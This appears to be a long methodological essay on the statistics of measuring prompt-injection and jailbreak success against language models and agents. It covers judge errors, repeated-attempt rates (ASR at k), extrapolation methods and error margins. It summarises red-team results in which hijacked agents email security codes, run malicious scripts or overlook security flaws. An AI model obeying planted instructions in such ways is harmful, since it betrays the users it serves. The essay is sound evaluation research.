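Chance accounts for some of the 29.1% of pairs that went from success to failure. An attack rarely helps an agent finish its work, so the 5.5% of pairs that went from failure to success are mostly due to chance. If chance turns about as many successes into failures as failures into successes, it also accounts for about 5.5 of the 29.1 points, which leaves 23.6 for the attack. This equals the fall in the overall completion rate, from 78.0% to 54.4%.

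The 5.5% probably understates the noise, because the attack will also have spoiled some runs that would otherwise have recovered by luck. The untrained agent's three runs without an attack give a rough check. Results were mixed on 33 tasks, which implies that two of these runs disagreed, on average, on about 14.7% of tasks, or about 7.3% in each direction.

Averaging over all the pairs also dilutes the effect of a planted instruction, because the attacking models asked for an injection in only 66.5% to 81.0% of runs, depending on the version. In 13.4% of the pairs that went from success to failure, the agent took the same actions both times and only its final message differed. In some of these, the simulated site returned a notice that the agent's submission had been blocked, and the agent passed this on to the user. Whether that should count as a successful attack depends on what the study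 is meant to estimate.

Such control runs matter more for some attacker goals than for others. An agent will hardly ever email a security code to a stranger unprompted, and a few runs without the attack are enough to confirm that. But one of the GitHub attacks tried to make a code reviewer overlook a security flaw, which reviewers sometimes do anyway. For a goal like that, the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same thing happens without the attack.

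### A judge that changes its verdict

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Larsen looked at requests for which a model had produced five identical answers at temperature zero. The judge's labels still varied for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at temperature 1, its provider's default, which probably contributed.

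*The Great Pretender* examines this problem in jailbreaks of chat models. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four ways of generating jailbreaks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They propose a metric under which an attack succeeds only if all of k verdicts call the result harmful. With each verdict r equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, the score for one prompt is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

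A single safe verdict makes this zero. The rule is the reverse of one that counts an attack as successful if any attempt works, and it quickly becomes strict as the number of verdicts grows. An answer that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time has a 35% chance of being called harmful ten times in a row.

Going from one verdict to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of model, attack and judge. But when the judge's temperature was zero, the number of verdicts made no difference. That would be very unlikely if the target model had written a new answer for each verdict, so the ten verdicts were probably all on the same answer. In that case the metric, as used here, measures how consistent the judge is and gives little evidence of how reliably the attack works on the model.

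The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the largest effect of the judge's temperature, a change of 54 percentage points. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate for a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to its results, raising the temperature lowers the success rate from 86% to 32% when an attack needs ten harmful verdicts to succeed. The drop is more believable, because the results give both rates and because a more random judge is more likely to return at least one harmless verdict in ten.

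The target model's temperature had no systematic effect. Changing it from 0 to 1 moved the success rate by at most 18 points, up for some attacks and down for others. This fits what Chouldechova and colleagues found about averages, but the evidence is weak because there were so few prompts. The results section mentions ten prompts, while an appendix gives error margins for 1,000. Ten is much more likely, since almost all the reported rates and differences are even numbers, as they would be if ten prompts were each run with five seeds, giving 50 results. If so, 18 points is nine results out of 50, and the test could easily miss a moderate effect of temperature. The fall from 86% to 32% would be from 43 results to 16, which is too large to dismiss as luck, though it comes from only ten prompts.

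A good judge that recognises a truly harmful answer 95% of the time will call it harmful ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so requiring ten harmful verdicts would discard 40% of the real successes. I therefore don't think Monteuuis and colleagues are right to regard the single-verdict rate as inflated and the ten-verdict rate as a correction. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is a simpler way to get consistent verdicts, but they can still be wrong.

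### Errors that more runs don't remove

The effect of a judge's errors on the attack success rate follows from counting. Let a be the true success rate, the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

Out of N runs, a × N really succeeded, and the judge counts TPR × a × N of them. The other (1 − a) × N failed, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a) × N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate that the tester should expect to see:

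expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. Both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On system A, it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The expected rates are

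- system A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- system B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The tester sees 46% and 60% and concludes that B is more vulnerable. More runs would only make the tester more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Judges do misjudge some systems more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

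False positives matter most when attacks seldom succeed, as with the best-defended agents. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. An agent that resisted every attack would still have an expected measured success rate of 5%. If the true rate were 1%, the expected measured rate would be about 5.9%, with 0.9% from real successes and 4.95% from false positives, so more than four out of five recorded successes would be mistakes.

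If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned around:

a = (expected ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of each system's runs by hand. The correction is only as good as those labels, and when the true rate is low, a small mistake in the FPR can make the corrected rate badly wrong.

### Model judges and programmed checks

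In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters when everything else stays the same. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends collections of attacks to language models and reports success rates. Most of its built-in judges check the answer for fixed patterns, such as phrases typical of a refusal. They then rescored the answers from three models with Grok-4.1 as the judge. These were single answers from models, not actions by agents.

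Grok-4.1 and the built-in judges disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one, called Misleading, on 97%. GPT-5.2 then independently scored the answers in the 22 categories. It agreed with Grok-4.1 on 89% of them and with the built-in judges on 72%, but in four categories it agreed more often with the built-in judges. This suggests that a language model is often, but not always, a better judge than a list of phrases. The strength of this evidence depends on the accuracy of GPT-5.2, which agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200.

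Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This is a worst case because their margin is the share of answers on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the overall success rate, just as chance differences between runs do.

AgentDojo's programmed checks mostly avoid these problems. A program that looks for the email with the stolen security code returns the same result every time, however the agent words its reply.

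Both a program and a model judge scored the browser runs in *AdvSim2Real*, so their verdicts can be compared directly. These runs involved no attack, and both scorers checked whether the agent had filled in the form correctly. If we take the program's verdict as the truth, the judge never rejected a correct form (a TPR of 100%), but it accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of failed runs, depending on the version of the agent. For the untrained agent, the program counted 25.6% of runs as successes and the judge counted 31.1%, as the formula predicts. The judge also missed arithmetic errors during training, accepting totals of 10,102 and 8,862 where the correct answer was 21,042.

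Programs make different mistakes. They detect only what the programmer thought of, so a check for one particular email can miss an agent that leaks the code in a calendar invitation. They also can't easily tell whether a reply conceals the attack from the user, which is why the competition run by Gray Swan used a second judge for that. A faulty check gives the same wrong verdict on every run, so repeating the test won't expose it. Finding such faults requires reading a sample of the transcripts, including some that the program scored as failed attacks.

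## How repeated attempts change the rate

An attacker whose attack works only some of the time can try again. AgentDojo and many other tests allow one attempt per scenario, so their rates describe an attacker who never retries. The attack success rate at k (ASR at k) is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be many times higher than the single-attempt rate.

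### One scenario and many scenarios

Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding each time it runs in one particular scenario, and that the outcome of one run doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

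1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 5%, this gives 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred.

This formula should be applied to each scenario separately and the results then averaged, because a benchmark's overall attack success rate is an average over scenarios with different values of p. With 100 scenarios and an average p of 5%, ASR at 100 is 99.4% if the attack has a 5% chance in every scenario, but only 5% if it always works in five scenarios and never works in the other 95. For a given average p, ASR at k is highest when all scenarios are equally difficult. The formula rises steeply for small p and then levels off, so raising p in some scenarios increases the average result less than lowering p by the same amount in others reduces it.

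When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it published a chart of rates for several values of k. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives them as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The attacks came from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan built the benchmark by selecting 4,700 strong attacks across 44 scenarios from a competition with about 1.8 million attempts. Some of the attacks come from the user. Anthropic reports results for indirect attacks alone and for all attacks together. The chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which could mean either, so the numbers may not be pure hijacking rates.

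If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38% of scenarios, and at least one of a hundred in 99%. The measured rates were 33.6%, which is close, and about 63%, which is far lower. A simple model fits much better if 37% of scenarios resist every attack and the rest have a 7.5% chance per attempt. It gives rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

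Other mixtures also fit the three published averages. If the resistant scenarios had a 0.02% chance per attempt instead of none, ASR at 100 attempts would barely change, at 63.7%, but ASR at 10,000 would be 95% instead of 63%.

How to interpret the rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Willison reads the ten attempts as ten different attacks, which is plausible for a test that draws on a collection. The whole benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario, and Gray Swan used only a subset for Anthropic's test, so a hundred attempts may have used nearly all the available attacks. In that case, the 63% is roughly the share of scenarios in which at least one attack in the collection works, and further attempts would add little without new attacks.

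Other tests of Opus 4.5 show the same unevenness. Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent against Shade, a Gray Swan program that can refine its attacks between attempts. Without extended thinking, the attack success rate was 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% for 200. If every case were equally difficult, the rate for 200 attempts would be about 75%. In the public competition that Gray Swan hosted, Dziemian and colleagues counted about 12,000 attempts on the model, or about 320 per scenario. Only 0.5% succeeded, but participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios at least once. They would have broken about 30 if the scenarios were equally difficult, though this estimate ignores that participants spread their efforts unevenly and learned as they went.

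### Twenty-five attempts at five tasks

In January 2025, CAISI tested the effect of repetition on an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. It attempted each of its five attacker's tasks, from the harmless email to the ransom demand, 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, five attempts would have raised the rate to almost 99%, so many of the attacks must have had little or no chance of working. Attacks that failed all 25 times may still have had a small chance, because an attack with a 2% chance per attempt fails 25 times in a row about 60% of the time.

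Attack success rates differed widely between the five tasks. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, but rarely got it to steal data on a large scale. The number of steps probably explains part of this. The ransom task required a series of emails and deletions. If a hijacked agent had a 95% chance of getting through each of ten steps, it would finish only 60% of the time, and every step gives the model another chance to notice that something is wrong. The ransom task is also more obviously harmful than sending one ordinary email or running a script, which coding agents do all the time.

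Repeated attempts make it harder to judge the damage from an average over different attacker's tasks. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to send a harmless email in 90% of attempts and to steal files in 5%, for an average of 47.5%. After 25 independent attempts, the email almost always succeeds and the theft succeeds 72% of the time, so the average is 86%. Most of the increase comes from the theft, but both averages would be the same if the two tasks' success rates were swapped. A tester should therefore report the attack success rate after k attempts (ASR at k) separately for each task.

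### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running AgentDojo's original 629 scenarios a thousand times each would take 629,000 runs. Researchers have looked for ways to predict ASR at large k from fewer attempts. Most of this work uses jailbreaks of chat models, and the results in this part are for chat models unless otherwise stated.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests to explain why averages rise so slowly. For each request, the chance that all attempts had failed shrank by a constant factor with each attempt, as the formula predicts. Across all requests, however, the share still unbroken fell far more slowly once most had succeeded, roughly as a power of k. They proved that this slower decline occurs when enough requests have success probabilities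 very close to zero. Each of these requests eventually succeeds, but at any k some still need many more attempts. Llama 3 8B had no such group, as every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, and its average rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a prediction method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density at p is proportional to

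pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹,

and its mean is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have probabilities near zero.

The tester tries each request n times and counts the successes, c. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of seeing c successes is

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items out of n, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer then finds the α and β that make the observed counts for all requests most probable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already proposed this way of fitting the distribution.

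The simpler baseline takes each request's observed rate, c/n, as its true probability. If a request failed in all 100 attempts, the baseline gives it no chance of ever succeeding. But a request with a true chance of 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing all of the first 100 attempts, and an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Because the baseline treats such requests as impossible, its predictions tend to be too low.

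With α and β fitted, the rate for a large number of attempts is approximately

ASR at k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k⁻ᵅ,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten multiplies the unbroken share by 10⁻ᵅ, so a larger α means that the rate approaches 100% faster. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but it contradicts their formula.) Their preferred version, the anchored estimator, starts from the rate actually measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

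ASR at k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n / k)ᵅ.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives a mean of 0.4 / 4.4, or 9.1%. The table compares this distribution with a case where every request has the same 9.1% rate.

| Attempts | Beta(0.4, 4) | Equal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

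The approximate formula gives 73% at 100 attempts, close to the exact 74%. With the anchored estimator, a tester who measured 73.6% at 100 attempts would multiply the remaining 26.4% by 0.1⁰·⁴, or 0.398. That leaves 10.5% unbroken at 1,000 attempts, for a predicted rate of 89.5%. Getting from there to 95% would take about 6,600 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, its anchored estimator predicted the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. In six of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the true rate was above 97%, which made it easier to predict. SABER was also more accurate in the other six, with an average error of about 2.5 points, compared with 17 for the baseline. SABER's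 largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

An older method draws a straight line through the measured rates on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the rates at different k aren't independent, since they come from the same runs, and that their precision varies with k. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. They suggest giving more attempts to the requests that have succeeded least often, because the difference between a 0.01% and a 1% chance per attempt has a very large effect at 1,000 attempts, while the difference between 25% and 75% has almost none.

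### When the prediction fails

These methods assume that a request has the same chance of success at every attempt. This does not hold for an attacker who learns between attempts, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers. The methods also assume that attempts are independent. If a provider blocks an account after several suspicious messages, later attempts fail because of earlier ones, and ASR at k will be lower than predicted.

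The fitted α and β apply only to the set of requests, attack, model and judge they were fitted on. Fitting on a random 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but a random half resembles the whole. Adding a different kind of item can change the results much more, especially over many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenarios with a 5% chance each, and its makers add 50 in which the attack can't work. The rate for one attempt falls only from 5% to 3.3%, while ASR at 1,000 attempts falls from 100% to 67%.

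The true probabilities may also not follow a Beta distribution. For Opus 4.5, the Beta distribution that matches the published rates at one and ten attempts (α about 1.15, β about 23) implies a rate of about 85% at a hundred attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. SABER fits the counts for each item rather than two averages, so this isn't a fair test of it, but it is a reason not to expect errors as small as 1.66 points on agents. If some scenarios are practically immune to a given collection of attacks, a smooth curve fitted to results from a few attempts can badly overestimate the rate after many.

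A judge's false positives also add up over repeated attempts, because one wrong verdict is enough to count a scenario as broken. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one failed attempt in 200 as a success, and makes these mistakes independently. Over 100 attempts, it would report at least one success in 39% of the scenarios that the agent defended every time. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5 allowed 100 attempts per environment and used a model as the judge, and Anthropic acknowledged that this judge might produce false positives. A tester who reports ASR at a large k should check the successful runs by hand, especially in scenarios with only one success.

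### Rankings that change with k

Suppose attack A always works in 20% of scenarios and never in the others, while attack B has a 10% chance of working on each attempt in every scenario. With one attempt, A is twice as successful as B. With three attempts, A's success rate is still 20%, but B's rises to about 27%.

Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods for jailbreaking GPT-4.1-mini changed with the number of attempts. One method randomly changes letters and capitals in the request. The other, ADV-LLM, adds text written by a trained model to the end of the request. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate for a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts, and at 1,000 their rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A comparison at one attempt would have identified the wrong method as the greater threat to a model that attackers can query freely.

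Results for agents show similar but smaller reversals. In the chart Willison describes, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have almost the same rate at one attempt (12.5% and 12.6%), but at a hundred attempts Gemini 3 Pro is more vulnerable (92.0% against 87.8%). In Anthropic's test of computer use, safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, while the rate for 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The last two rates match 12 and 13 out of 14 scenarios, so the rise could easily be chance. Still, the test gives no sign that the safeguards would stop an attacker with 200 attempts, even though the single-attempt rates alone would suggest that they would.

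Attacks can also have nearly the same success rate per attempt in two settings but succeed at least once in very different shares of scenarios. When Anthropic later gave an attacker 200 attempts per scenario against Claude Opus 5, the success rate per attempt was about 0.55% for both coding and computer use, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios.

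Comparing two methods' success rates is meaningless when the values of k differ. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize one such comparison, in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one called GCG. GCG takes 500 steps to improve a piece of text that is added to the request, and Huang and colleagues then generated one answer with the final version. Their own method left the request unchanged and varied the model's sampling settings. It generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most harmful answer for the judge.

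The 89% is therefore close to an ASR at 392, while the 31% is a rate for one attempt. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of GCG's intermediate texts, so that both methods get the same number of attempts.

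They also measured how much an attacker can achieve by resampling alone. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, each with about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the success credited to the jailbreaking methods may have come from the number of attempts. A study of agents that reports ASR at k for a sophisticated attack should also run a plain version of the same instruction k times.

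### Which attacker the rate describes

For small k, no Beta distribution is necessary. Suppose a tester has run one scenario n times and seen c successes. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of those runs. C(n − c, k) of these selections contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. This gives two estimates:

- at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- all k attempts succeed: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

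The tester calculates both estimates for each scenario, then averages each one across scenarios. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would be correct on average if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, but they require at least k runs of each scenario.

With 6 successes in 10 runs, the plain success rate is 60%. For k = 3, the same runs give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 4/120) and a 17% chance of three successes (20/120).

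Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives rates that are too low on average. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%, the tester runs the scenario twice, and k is 2. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is 75%. A quarter of the time both runs fail and the calculation gives 0%. Half the time one succeeds and it gives 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% in these cases, which averages to 75%.

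"At least one of k" describes an attacker who can retry freely and needs to succeed only once, for instance by sending an assistant a new email every day until it forwards a password. The value of k should reflect how many attempts the attacker could really make. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the user notices and blocks the attacker after 10% of failures, even an attacker who never gives up succeeds only about 34% of the time.

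The plain rate applies when an attacker has only one chance, such as one email to a company that will block the sender if the attack fails. It is also the right rate for predicting the number of victims. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each has a 2% chance of being hijacked, the attacker can expect about 200 victims. ASR at 10,000 gives only the probability of at least one victim, which is almost 100%.

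"All of k" describes an attacker who must succeed every time, as in a fraud that only works if an agent alters every one of five monthly invoices. The same formula can measure defence. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test agents that work with a simulated user, counting a run as a success when the agent obeys all the security rules. The score is therefore the chance that the agent obeys the rules in all k runs, and subtracting it from 100% gives the attacker's chance of at least one success in k.

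In the part of the study that varied the simulated user's temperature, the agents resisted 72.2% of the time in a single run and held out through all five runs 59.6% of the time. Five attempts therefore raised the attacker's success rate from 28% to 40%. If all scenarios were equally difficult, the rate would have risen to 80%. Repetition helped attacks through notes from a collaborator, which went from 8.8% to 20.6%, more than attacks through retrieved emails, which went from 48.5% to 57.1%. Not every failure was a hijacking, since a few tasks contained only legitimate requests.

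An attack that has worked once may not work reliably. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the models they had originally broken, and many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. A 50% average success rate can mean very different odds for an attacker who needs five successes in a row. If every attack has a 50% chance per run, about 3% of attacks will succeed all five times. If half of the attacks always work and the other half never work again, 50% will. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to rerun each attack several times and record its results separately.

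## Estimating vulnerability with honest error margins

Suppose a tester runs attacks on an agent 1,000 times and 300 of them succeed. The measured rate is 30%, and the standard error indicates how far it typically lies from the true rate. For n independent runs and a rate p, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

This gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 27% to 33%. A sound method produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of studies.

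The formula treats every run as independent. But the 1,000 runs may be 20 repeats of 50 scenarios, all with the same attack wording. If the agent is unusually resistant to that wording, the results will underestimate its vulnerability, and more runs with the same wording won't correct the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a related mistake in ordinary benchmarks. Testers who pool several answers to each question as if they were independent get the wrong standard error, because answers to the same question resemble each other.

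### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the tester has S scenarios and T wordings, tries every wording in every scenario, and runs each combination R times. The variance of the measured rate, which is the square of its standard error, is

V = vS/S + vT/T + vST/(S × T) + vR/(S × T × R).

Here vS is the variance between scenarios, some of which are easier to attack than others, and vT is the variance between wordings. The interaction variance, vST, is large if a wording that works well in one scenario often works badly in another. vR is the chance variation between runs of the same wording in the same scenario.

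*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the full version of this formula, which also has terms for temperature and the choice of judge.

In an invented example, the true rate is 30% and the variance components are 0.04, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. They add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a single run (0.3 × 0.7). A vT of 0.02 means that success rates have a standard deviation of 14 points across wordings, which is modest compared with about 40 points for the memory attacks on Kimi K2.6.

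With 50 scenarios, one wording and 20 runs of each combination,

V = 0.04/50 + 0.02/1 + 0.05/50 + 0.10/1,000 = 0.0219,

so the standard error is 14.8 points, ten times what the simple formula gives. The single wording accounts for 91% of the variance. If the tester uses 20 wordings and runs each combination once, V falls to 0.00195 and the standard error to 4.4 points. The table adds two other designs.

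| Scenarios | Wordings | Runs of each combination | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 14.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.4 points |

A hundred runs spread over ten wordings estimate vulnerability better than a thousand runs with one wording, even if each of the thousand uses a different scenario. The first design is worth about 10 truly independent runs and the last about 108.

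The simple formula assumes that each run has its own independently chosen scenario and wording, which is almost never true in tests of agents.

These standard errors are for a broad estimand, the average rate over all scenarios and wordings of the kind tested. A tester who wants to generalize less can leave out some of the terms:

| What the rate should describe | 50 scenarios, 1 wording, 20 runs | 50 scenarios, 20 wordings, 1 run |
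| --- | --- | --- |
| These scenarios and wordings only | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| New scenarios, same wordings | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| New scenarios and new wordings | 14.8 points | 4.4 points |

The simple formula's 1.4 points is too large for the fixed set and far too small for the other rows. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's work on statistical models for ordinary benchmarks, gives a real example of the difference between the first two rows. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

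A tester who used only one wording can't calculate the 14.8 points from the results, because one wording doesn't show how much the rate varies between wordings. The tester can borrow an estimate of vT from another study or state that the rate applies only to that wording.

### Spending a fixed number of runs

Repeating a run reduces only the last term of the formula. In the first design, that term is already only 0.0001 out of 0.0219, so a tester who can do another 1,000 runs should use them to test new wordings. If a different wording is already available for each of the 50 scenarios, running each scenario 20 times with its own wording takes even less work. The standard error is then 4.8 points, nearly as low as with the full 50 by 20 grid, but the tester can't tell whether an attack failed because the scenario was hard or because the wording was weak.

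Messing compared ways of allocating a testing budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with an answer key. Asking each question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the variance split. That plan added questions first and, once those ran out, added new phrasings of the instructions.

Some studies of agents still use most of their runs for repetition. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports 1,200 runs, covering two tasks, two models, three styles of attack text and two tag conditions, with 50 repeats of each combination. This design can show fairly precisely how the styles compare on those two tasks, but it provides much less information about other tasks. With the components from the invented example, using only two scenarios would contribute 14 points to the standard error regardless of the number of repeats.

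Stable results across repeats can also be falsely reassuring. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested one agent three times on 155 cases in 30 categories. The number of successful attacks varied by at most one in 27 of the categories, including 16 where it was identical each time. The paper concludes that its overall results are reasonably robust to chance. This is good evidence that vR is small for that agent, but it isn't evidence about the other three components.

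*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) seems to give the opposite advice. It analyses 60,000 runs of agents on a programming benchmark, where single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass was used, and recommends several runs per task. Both pieces of advice can be right, because the paper is about detecting whether one agent beats another by two or three points on a fixed set of tasks. With no option to add tasks, repeating runs is the only way to gain precision.

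*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than from inconsistency on the same task. In the invented example with one wording, it is (0.04 + 0.05) / (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.10), or 47%. Repeating a scenario helps less as this share rises. A repeat is almost as useful as a new scenario when the share is near zero, and adds almost nothing when it is near 100%. Miller works out a case in the middle, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two answers per question cut the variance of the estimate by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

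Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove vR, because the variance can move into the differences between questions. In the same evenly spread case with a one-token answer, temperature zero turns every probability above a half into 1 and every other into 0. The variance between questions then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

Since testers don't know the components in advance, Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors likely to matter. For an attack on an agent, the pilot could use 20 scenarios, 10 wordings and two runs of each combination. Testers need a second run of at least some combinations to separate vR from the interaction.

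A single faulty wording can badly distort such a pilot. On MMLU, differences in phrasing explained 2.7% of the variance across four versions of the instructions. A fifth version omitted the request to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised phrasing's share of the variance to 70%. The equivalent in an attack test is a paraphrase that no longer asks for the attacker's task.

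The largest source of variance may also be one that the tester hasn't varied. When Messing had three models judge the safety of chatbot answers, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%. Using three judges, five versions and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Programmed checks like AgentDojo's avoid differences between judges, but these may well affect an attack test that relies on a single model as judge.

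### Choosing the right interval

The simplest case is a test with one run per scenario and scenarios that have little in common. The familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side still works badly if successes are rare. With 2 successes in 50 runs, it goes from −1.4% to 9.4%, and with none it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

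For 2 successes in 50, the 95% Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.5%. The method also suits many runs of one scenario with one wording, as long as the tester doesn't generalize to other scenarios.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for its AgentDojo results. Two attack templates never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 144 scenarios, which gives an interval of 0% to 2.6%. AgentDojo's Banking environment has the same number of scenarios, made by pairing 16 user tasks with nine injection tasks. If the model refuses one injection task, it will probably do so in all 16 scenarios that contain it. The interval is calculated as if those 16 results were independent, so it is likely too narrow.

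When results come in groups like this, the tester needs a clustered standard error. If all scenarios have the same number of runs, the tester can find each scenario's success rate, take the standard deviation of those rates, and divide it by the square root of the number of scenarios. In the invented example with one wording, the scenario rates have a standard deviation of about 31 points, so the standard error is 31/√50, or about 4.4 points. Miller's general formula also covers groups of unequal size. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it gave a standard error three times as large as the simple formula did. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error was only 10% larger.

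Resampling, or bootstrapping, does the same job for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as ASR at k. A computer draws 50 scenarios at random from the 50 tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs from each. It recalculates the statistic, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The computer must draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

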